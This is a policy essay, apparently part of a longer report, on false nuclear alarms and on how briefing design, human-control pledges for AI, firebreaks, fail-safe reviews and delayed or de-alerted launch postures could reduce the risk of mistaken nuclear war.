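The marked change was in the other group, where support for nuclear use rose by more than 12 percentage points once a smaller strike was available. Nearly one in five of those who had rejected the larger strike (169 people) switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which one participant called "kind of like a bargain".

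Some of that rise is perfectly consistent. A person can think that 2 million deaths are too many and 100,000 acceptable, and would then reject the first strike and accept the second. The first group shows roughly how many people think so, because the researchers assigned participants at random and 31.6 per cent of that group accepted the smaller strike on its own. The second group reached 40.0 per cent. The difference,

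40.0 − 31.6 = 8.4 percentage points,

is the part that consistent preferences do not easily explain. Both groups ended up with the same three options, so what differed was which strike they had seen first. A briefer who opens with the most destructive plan might make the next one easier to accept.

The facts in a briefing also affect people's choices. About one in seven participants chose a nuclear strike when the scenario did not mention American deaths, and more than one in five did when it mentioned 100 deaths.

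A survey about starting a nuclear war, answered without time pressure, is weak evidence of what a president would do under attack, and weaker evidence of what a warning officer would do. About 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war. Drawing on the survey, Daniel Post, who co-wrote the study and is a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, suggests in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, the military and the National Security Council before ordering nuclear use when the decision is not urgent. That would help against a rash first strike, but not against a false alarm, which always looks urgent.

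Weiner, who built the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, tested a simpler change, which was to include not launching in the list of options. She found that more people then chose not to launch than when the list contained only strikes, Scientific American reports. Those who switched were mainly people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. She infers that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought of it in the moment. That is plausible, though listing an option also suggests that the experimenter considers it acceptable. The article gives no percentages, so it does not show how large the effect was.

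Weiner wants every nuclear briefing to present "do not launch" as prominently as the strike options. Arithmetic of Compassion would add "pause and verify" on the same page. Weiner sees no harm in this. A supporter of deterrence might object that an enemy who learned of the change would expect more hesitation, but presidents can already refuse to launch, so the change would reveal little. Any list of options influences the choice, and one that shows only strikes pushes people toward striking.

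This research may be easiest to apply further down the reporting chain. A reporting screen could show "no confidence" in the same size as "high confidence" and in an equally prominent position, and include "sensors disagree" as a separate answer. Hawaii's alert system used the same prompt for drills and real alerts, which did nothing to make the officer reconsider.

### What the pledges on human control require

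Most government promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", one of several statements quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Also in 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI in their command systems under human control.

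Campaigners have also proposed firebreaks, which are barriers that stop an AI system's output from leading directly to nuclear use, and fail-safe reviews, which are independent inspections of the whole system.

| Measure | What it asks of an operator | Does it bind? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement (2024) | Nothing specific | No | No |
| US law (2024) | To act physically before a presidential order takes effect | As a statement of policy, with no penalty | Congress, by questioning officials |
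| UN resolution 80/23 (2025) | Nothing directly | No | Whether a state has published a policy, but not what it does |
| Firebreaks (proposed) | To approve any step that leads towards nuclear use | Only if states adopt them | Inspectors, for physical barriers |
| Fail-safe reviews | To let reviewers examine their work | Only if a government orders one | Reviewers with access to secrets |

All three official texts would permit a catastrophe that began with bad machine advice. If an AI system reported a 90 per cent chance of attack, a warning officer accepted it, the president ordered a strike and the crews turned their keys, people would have made every decision. The key turns would satisfy the American requirement for positive human action, although the crews had never seen the evidence. Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that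 the worst risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and not from giving it authority over the weapons.

Some of the other statements would cover the assessment of an alarm as well as the launch. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and a warning officer informs such a decision. A 2023 American draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the promise, but Kimball notes that the published version left it out. The United States used the word "informing" again in a report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its report to the same conference, Russia promised that human judgement would play "a decisive role" but did not mention warning.

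Even the broader promise does not define what the person has to do, so an officer who clicks "confirm" without looking at the data counts as involved. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that China and the United States could use the term "meaningful human control" for very different levels of machine autonomy, and he wants them to agree on a definition, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, similarly complains that the principle has no agreed definitions and no way of holding anyone to account.

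Compliance would be hard to check even with a definition. Satellites let states count each other's missile launchers, but they can't show whether an officer looked at the raw data before accepting a machine's conclusion. A government could show visiting inspectors a warning centre where people checked everything, then change the software the following week.

The pledges are also easy to make because they forbid something that few people want. Even Peters (2026), who argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* for using language models to study how a conflict might escalate, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The pledges are still worth having because they rule out a fully automatic launch, at least on paper, and an official who objects to a new system can cite them. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability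 in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step and say much work remains.

Meanwhile, software is moving into the part of the system that the pledges barely cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, including interpreting vast streams of data. He did not say whether that includes missile warnings. Scharre and Depp think nuclear operations are a low priority for the Pentagon's AI programmes for now.

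### Firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

The firebreaks proposal is still at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to write a menu of specific safeguards. The partners plan to test these safeguards in tabletop exercises for the American system and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether these safeguards would work there.

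Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, has proposed, for example, that AI assisting early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that military planners should not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. The physical separation is easier to inspect than the limit on targeting, and it works whoever is on duty. It would prevent a software fault from launching a missile by itself.

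However, people can pass a warning across that gap by telephone. In June 1980 SAC's faulty display could not start a bomber's engines, but the crews started them because people passed on an alert. If an AI system wrongly persuades an officer that an attack is under way, the officer carries the error across the gap. Preventing this would require a further rule, for instance that nobody may report high confidence on the AI's assessment alone. Operators would then have a definite requirement to follow, and an inspector could check compliance against the records of past alarms.

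The restriction on targeting also matters because, as Kimball warns, algorithms could give leaders under pressure a menu of possible responses. Formally, a person would still choose, but the software would determine which strikes appeared and in what order. In the experiment on Iran, seeing a worse strike first probably shifted about 8 per cent of people, and the experiment's designers had not tried to find the most persuasive order.

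A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses of this kind before an alarm exposes them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in its defence act for 2022. The Initiative now wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that tests could show whether it worked. The Initiative argues that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

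Unlike foreign inspectors, reviewers with full access could trace where AI enters the chain, feed the system false data and watch whether the officers notice. They could also look at intelligence reports, which may contain machine errors that staff at the warning centre don't know about, as in the case of the Chinese ship. But outsiders would have to take the results on trust, since a state might announce that it had held a review but would probably not list the faults.

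A review does not fix anything by itself. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD understood the danger but lacked the money for a separate test computer. Shanahan adds that no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, so exercises are crucial but insufficient. The same limits apply to reviews and to the firebreaks project's tabletop games.

Kimball's own remedy is regular reports to an international group of experts, backed by independent audits. An audit could confirm that a written procedure exists, that officers have practised it and that they followed it in past alarms. This would fall far short of proving that they would follow it in a crisis, but it would let people check more than they can under any of the present pledges.

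### Petrov departed from his instructions

Petrov's case weakens the argument for more procedures, because he gave the right answer by disregarding an instruction to rely on the computer. The American duty officer who held back an urgent conference in October 1979 also departed from procedure. At Three Mile Island, the crew made the accident worse by following their training. People who write rules cannot foresee every fault, and a bad rule misleads everyone who follows it.

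This last point undermines some of the benefit of having two people check. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a procedure reduces an operator's failure rate from 16 to 6 per cent for the kinds of false alarm its authors foresaw. The other 5 per cent of false alarms are of a kind they did not foresee, and the procedure leads everyone to accept them. For one operator the failure rate is

0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.107

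or about 11 per cent. For two operators who otherwise fail independently it is

0.95 × 0.06² + 0.05 × 1 = 0.053

or about 5 per cent. If the procedure instead tells operators to use and report their own judgement whenever an alarm does not fit, they fail on the unforeseen alarms at their old rate of 16 per cent.

| | One operator | Two operators |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 16% | 2.6% |
| Rigid procedure | 11% | 5% |
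| Procedure that leaves room for judgement | 6.5% | 0.5% |

The rigid procedure helps a lone operator but makes a pair perform worse, because it makes them fail together. The procedure that leaves room for judgement does best in both cases, but it depends on operators recognising that an alarm does not fit, which the Halden crews found hard.

The objection holds against rigid procedures, but Petrov's case does not count against procedures in general. His instructions were bad because they required him to ignore evidence in front of him. A better rule would have required roughly what he did: check the equipment, look at the sensor picture, consider whether five missiles made sense, and report his doubt. Under that rule, an ordinary officer could have reached the same conclusion without disobeying anyone. The Soviet policy of waiting for explosions was also a rule.

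Some of what Petrov knew, such as why a top reliability rating was suspicious, would never have been written into a rule. An enemy could also learn a written rule and exploit it, which it could not do with private judgement. If it knew that officers dismiss any attack with only a few missiles, it could begin with a few. The instruction should therefore list what to examine and leave the conclusion to the officers.

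A procedure that requires officers to report doubts will work only if they dare to do so. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. Petrov's reprimand and STRATCOM's talk of "mission failure" discourage warning officers from reporting doubts. An equivalent protection for them would have to cover honest doubts that turn out to be wrong, including doubts about a real attack. It would also have to cover officers who report an attack that never happened, or they would learn to play down every alarm.

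Somebody also has to act on the reports. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the crew cut back the emergency pumps, as the crew at Three Mile Island later would. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos asking the company to send new instructions to all its customers, but it had not done so when Three Mile Island's valve stuck open eighteen months later.

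Procedures can also become mere paperwork. In 2009 a study in eight hospitals around the world found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams began using a safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, mostly because the province required them to report on it, researchers found no significant fall in deaths. They could not observe how carefully the surgical teams used the lists, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

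The same may happen to required doubt. Slovic and colleagues want nuclear decisions to include structured dissent, in which someone is assigned to argue against the leading view. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, groups thought more widely when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A warning centre would do better to ask its officers for separate written estimates and then hear first from the most doubtful officer, who would believe the argument they were making.

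## Delaying the decision or the launch

American warning teams have only about three minutes to check a warning, because the president may want to launch before the incoming missiles land. A state that gave up launching on warning, or made its launch orders reversible, could give its officers more time to check whether an attack was real.

### How long false alarms last

In Blair's timetable for a missile fired from Russia, the president has about seven minutes to decide, ending at minute 17. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a maximum of 12 minutes, which would move the deadline to about minute 22. They also report that land-based missiles take two minutes to launch and submarine missiles take 12. The submarine missiles don't set the deadline, because a submarine at sea doesn't need to fire before the warheads land.

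Known false alarms often outlasted that deadline:

| False alarm | When people could be sure it was false |
|---|---|
| October 1962, United States | When nothing exploded near Tampa |
| January 1978, Soviet Union | About 7 minutes before the projected impact |
| November 1979, United States | Minute 8 |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Staff disbelieved it within minutes, but the conference ended at minute 32 |
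| September 1983, Soviet Union | Minute 23 |

Only the alarm of November 1979 was clearly over by minute 17. Petrov became certain a minute after even the later deadline. But all five alarms were over in little more than half an hour, so an hour's delay would have been enough, and a state would not have to wait days to be safe from errors like these. A deliberate intrusion into the warning software might take much longer to trace, and it can take days to work out who fired a real missile.

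### Four ways to wait

The simplest change is a rule against launching on warning alone. Brown and Lewis want the president to drop the requirement for a prompt response and tell the armed forces to plan on withholding their weapons for days or longer. Some forces would stay on alert, but crews would train to retaliate slowly. If leaders kept to the rule, a faulty satellite or computer could not start a war by itself. A frightened president could still break the rule, since the missiles would be as ready as before. The word "alone" also leaves room for argument, because a false alarm and a mistaken intelligence report might together seem to justify a launch.

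Launch after detonation, as the Canadian Pugwash Group calls it, has a more definite trigger. In *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, Phillips and Starr (2006) propose a version in which crews complete every step except the last while the supposed missiles are in flight. The crews launch immediately from the surviving silos if detectors register a nuclear explosion at the predicted time, and stand down if they don't. This delays retaliation by only a few minutes, and a false alarm caused by sunlight on a cloud would not trigger a launch because there would be no explosion to detect.

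Phillips and Starr say the risk of war from a false warning would fall to zero if the United States and Russia adopted the policy. That is almost right, but people can misread an explosion too. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash off southern Africa that looked like a small nuclear test. A White House panel thought it was probably not an explosion, many intelligence analysts disagreed, and experts still argue about it. Requiring a missile warning as well as an explosion rules out most such mistakes, but a single missile fired by accident would meet both conditions and could bring full retaliation. To keep the delay short, Phillips and Starr would send the detonation signal straight to the silos. The president would have to authorise the launch beforehand, and nobody would have time to check what had exploded.

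Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes letting the president order a response that the forces would carry out only after a few hours. He calls this "decide under attack". Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, thinks after watching many exercises that a president would very likely be unsure whether an attack was real. Under his plan, the president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the forces would still carry it out if the president died in a real attack. The plan therefore also guards against a president being too uncertain to respond to a real attack.

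The risk of a mistaken launch then depends on two things:

chance of a mistaken launch = chance that the president gives the order × chance that nobody cancels it

Suppose that a president who faces a convincing false alarm would order an immediate launch 20 per cent of the time. A delayed order that can be cancelled is easier to give, so suppose the president would give it 60 per cent of the time, and that cancellation would fail 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a mistaken launch falls from 20 per cent to 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6 per cent. On these invented figures, the delayed order would be worse than the present system only if cancellation failed more than a third of the time.

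Winnefeld thinks cancellation could fail only through an extraordinary coincidence, such as the loss of the whole command system in peacetime just after a false alarm. An enemy could try to cause this deliberately. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues support the plan in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), but recognise that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems, provoke an order and then cut communications. They expect the delay and the remaining channels to prevent a launch. A bigger gap is that Winnefeld would allow an immediate launch if the president felt certain, so the plan offers no protection against a false alarm that everyone believes.

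De-alerting makes a quick launch physically impossible. Brown and Lewis list several proposals, including pinning open a safety switch in each missile, piling several metres of soil on the silos, and storing the warheads somewhere else. President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in 1991 when he took all American bombers off day-to-day alert. De-alerting is the only one of these changes that would also delay a launch by a rogue crew or by a leader acting on a sudden impulse.

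| | False alarm from sensors | Accidental explosion or single stray missile | Unauthorised launch | First strike by a leader who wrongly expects an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch on warning alone | Prevents war if leaders keep the rule | Leaves days to investigate | No effect | No effect |
| Launch after detonation | Prevents war | Leaves almost no time to investigate | No effect | No effect |
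| Delayed order | Prevents war if the president chooses the delay and cancels in time | Leaves hours to investigate | No effect | No effect, unless the delay covers first strikes |
| De-alerting | Prevents war | Leaves hours or days to investigate | Slows it | Slows it |

None of the four does much to prevent a mistaken first strike. Waiting reveals a false alarm, because nothing explodes, but it may never give conclusive evidence to a leader who wrongly believes that an enemy will attack next week.

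### Whether a state can afford to wait

Supporters of prompt launch answer that a state that waits may have no weapons left to launch. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes silo missiles as valuable because they respond faster than any other American nuclear weapon, and waiting would give up that advantage. Falcone and colleagues reply that hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike, based on simulations by MIT researchers.

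The United States could retaliate from submarines even if all its land-based missiles were destroyed. Phillips and Starr estimated that fewer than 100 warheads, under 5 per cent of the 2,000 each side then kept ready, would do unacceptable damage. An American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads by independent estimates, and several submarines are normally at sea. Two surviving submarines would therefore carry enough warheads to meet Phillips and Starr's estimate.

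That reasoning assumes that retaliation only has to be terrible enough to deter an attack. American planners have also wanted "damage limitation", destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, which requires speed and many warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) objects that this aim gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. It cites a report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants to give damage limitation less emphasis. If he succeeds, there will be one less reason to launch promptly.

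The threat to leaders and communications is a more serious objection, since a surviving submarine is useless if nobody can send it an order. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) favours absorbing an attack before responding, but warns that parts of the American communications network still use 1950s technology and badly need upgrading. A state that wants to wait safely has to pay for communications that work after an attack. The delayed order partly avoids this problem, because the forces would already have their instructions.

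Phillips and Starr add that an attacker doesn't need to be certain of retaliation to be deterred. They don't want the two sides to verify launch after detonation, since an enemy unsure that a state will wait has to allow for a prompt launch. But an unverified promise does little to calm the other side. Russian officers would have no proof that the Americans would wait longer, and no new reason to wait longer themselves.

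The main objection to de-alerting is that states might race to undo it. The Obama administration concluded in its 2010 review of nuclear policy that lower alert rates could tempt an adversary to attack before the United States had finished raising them again. An earlier Pentagon advisory panel made a similar argument. If both sides needed 24 hours to put their missiles back in service and one started an hour before the other, it would have an hour in which it could attack an opponent whose missiles did not work. The opponent would know this and rush to restore its own.

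If the opponent also has several submarines at sea, an attack in that hour would gain very little, because the submarines could still retaliate with hundreds of warheads. The race is therefore dangerous mainly for a state that depends on the weapons it has disabled. But submarines exempt from de-alerting can also fire on a false alarm. The safest combination for the United States would probably be to de-alert its silo-based missiles and keep its submarines ready, but forbid them to launch on warning.

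Submarines may not stay hidden forever. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), drones and AI are likely to expose mobile missile launchers on land first, because the technology for finding submarines is still immature. A state that lost confidence in its hidden weapons might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

### How the answer differs between countries

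The National Security Archive notes that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the quick-reaction posture that allows launch on warning when they were candidates, but neither changed it in office. In 2013 Obama's administration directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, while keeping the ability to do it. *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Colby told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the Pentagon would not carry out a formal review because the 2018 review was sufficient. The Pentagon is conducting a less formal strategy review instead. In September Kimball called on the major nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation. The option remains for now, and the United States could give it up most easily because it has a large submarine force.

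Russia's doctrine of November 2024 permits launch on warning without requiring it. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), translated by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute, lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible and leaves the decision to the president. One condition is "reliable information" that ballistic missiles are on their way. The doctrine does not define "reliable", which is worrying because Petrov's computer gave a false alarm its top reliability rating. Another condition is a strike on military sites that would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged long-range bombers at several Russian bases, which arguably met that condition, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

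Russia would lose more by waiting than the United States would, because it relies more heavily on missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, and analysts believe it keeps fewer submarines at sea. Still, if Podvig is right, Soviet planners were prepared to wait for explosions even though they assumed only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers would survive.

China seems to be giving up some of the delay it once had before it could launch. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and outside experts believed for decades that it stored most warheads apart from its missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 and projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

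The same Pentagon report describes a Chinese effort to build an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which resembles launch on warning. Korda (2026) sets out the evidence in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, about when NORAD has to report. Large radars can probably confirm it. The Pentagon also thinks that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles and fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024. Erickson (2025) lists those launches as part of the same posture.

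This is fairly good evidence that China is building the equipment to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that its leaders have decided to do so. Nearly all of it comes from the Pentagon, and Korda's team has not found enough in commercial satellite images to confirm the claim about the silos. China's position is understandable, since it has far fewer warheads than the United States and its silos are as easy to find as anyone's. But its officers would rely on a new warning system whose typical faults they have had little time to learn. The Soviet system that raised the alarm in 1983 had formally been in service for less than a year. According to the Pentagon, China has also shown no interest in an agreement with the United States to announce missile launches in advance, although such an agreement might prevent some false alarms.

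A missile could cross between India and Pakistan in under ten minutes. The fixed steps in the American timetable take 20 minutes, so launch on warning is hardly possible for either country. Both have generally stored warheads separately from missiles in peacetime, which amounts to de-alerting. India's accidental firing of a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 showed the value of waiting. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. A better sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was coming, because it was real.

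For these two countries, the greater danger is a conventional war that threatens nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, although India has denied hitting a suspected storage site. A government that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them early, and waiting for an explosion would not help. India is also sending submarines to sea with nuclear missiles. These make it safer to wait for proof of an attack, but the warheads have to be on board, which removes some of the physical delay before a launch.

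### The argument for responding faster

Some strategists conclude from the same timetable that the United States needs a quicker response. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons may leave a president no time to respond. They quote an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could strike six minutes after launch, and note that other cruise missiles fly low enough to avoid radar. They suggest that the president should decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose the matching response and order it.

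They don't claim this is an attractive choice. They weigh it against building forces that can absorb a first strike, striking first on the basis of intelligence, and placing missiles close to an enemy to push it into negotiations. They concede that AI has failed many times and that a system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns from repeated games of Go. They mainly object that American plans did not account for the loss of decision time.

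Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, describes two modes for the software. In manual mode, it would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response they had chosen for such an attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. A president might switch on automatic mode during a crisis, after telling the enemy. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

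Their best argument is that the president would otherwise have to decide how to respond under terrible pressure and with no practice. A response chosen calmly beforehand may well be better, but choosing it in advance would not help establish whether an attack was real. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That misdescribes the manual mode, but in automatic mode software would decide whether an attack was under way.

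Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that an automatic system deters an enemy from trying to win by killing the president. A delayed order also provides some of this deterrence, because the forces would carry it out even if the president died. It works only if the president lives long enough to give the order, but the delay leaves hours to discover a mistake.

Automation would not do much about the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin, either. If a missile arrives in six minutes and silo missiles need two to five minutes to launch, the system has between one and four minutes for everything else, including detection. It could not respond to a cruise missile its sensors had not detected. Submarines could retaliate however little warning there was. Lowther and McGiffin recognise that forces able to absorb a first strike might deter an attack, but object that this option would mean American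 deaths and the cost of rebuilding the arsenal. The deaths are a weak objection, because launching sooner would not stop missiles already on their way.

Automatic mode would also be in use when a false alarm was most dangerous, with no officer or president to catch the error. The hypothetical sensor described earlier gives a serious false alarm on one day in 1,000, so the chance of at least one during a ten-day crisis is about 1 per cent. If the algorithms caught nine out of ten false alarms, about one such crisis in 1,000 would end in nuclear war by mistake. If false alarms became ten times as common in a crisis, the proportion would be about one in 100. These figures are invented.

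People often compare the proposed American system to the Soviet system Perimeter. According to Phillips and Starr, Perimeter cannot order a launch unless detectors have registered nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin describe it as reacting to a loss of contact with the leadership, and do not mention that condition. If Phillips and Starr are right, the American system would launch on a warning that would not be enough for Perimeter to order a launch.

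Even people who want more AI in missile warning usually don't want it to decide whether to launch. Chris McGuire, who suggested an American pledge on the subject while working at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would greatly improve detection, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

### An officer who can change their mind

Delay makes an early mistake less important, whether the officer believed a false alarm or doubted a real one. Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary sergeant at Buckley, who has less than two minutes to assess a warning from software that hides the raw data. With a delayed order, he can report the warning, keep checking it and correct his report while the correction can still affect the outcome.

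The earlier crisis example shows how much the later evidence could matter. In that example, an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. Suppose that radars would detect a real attack 95 per cent of the time and would show nothing 99 per cent of the time if there were no attack. Suppose also that a real attack would produce a detectable explosion 99 times in 100.

| Time | If the alarm is false | Chance of an attack | If the alarm is real | Chance of an attack |
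|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 4 | Alarm | 91% | Alarm | 91% |
| Minute 15 | Radars see nothing | 34% | Radars see missiles | 99.9% |
| Minute 35 | Nothing explodes | 0.5% | Warheads explode | Near certainty |

At minute 17, when a president who wanted to launch on warning would have to decide, the false alarm still appears to have a one-in-three chance of being a nuclear attack. By minute 35 that chance has fallen almost to zero, without any officer needing exceptional judgement or courage. In the case of the real attack, an officer who had wrongly dismissed it would have learned of the mistake by minute 15.

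A delay would also let officers report doubtful alarms more freely, since a false report would do less harm. But someone has to keep looking for evidence after the report is made, and people who have committed to a conclusion are often slow to abandon it. A president who has just ordered a nuclear strike, for example, may be reluctant to accept a sergeant's report of a software fault.

Delaying a launch order and launching only after a detonation differ in what happens if nobody acts. After a delayed order, the missiles will fly unless someone cancels it, so an officer who discovers a fault in the warning must get word to the president in time. Under launch after detonation, the crews would stand down when nothing exploded, even if the officer failed to reach anyone.
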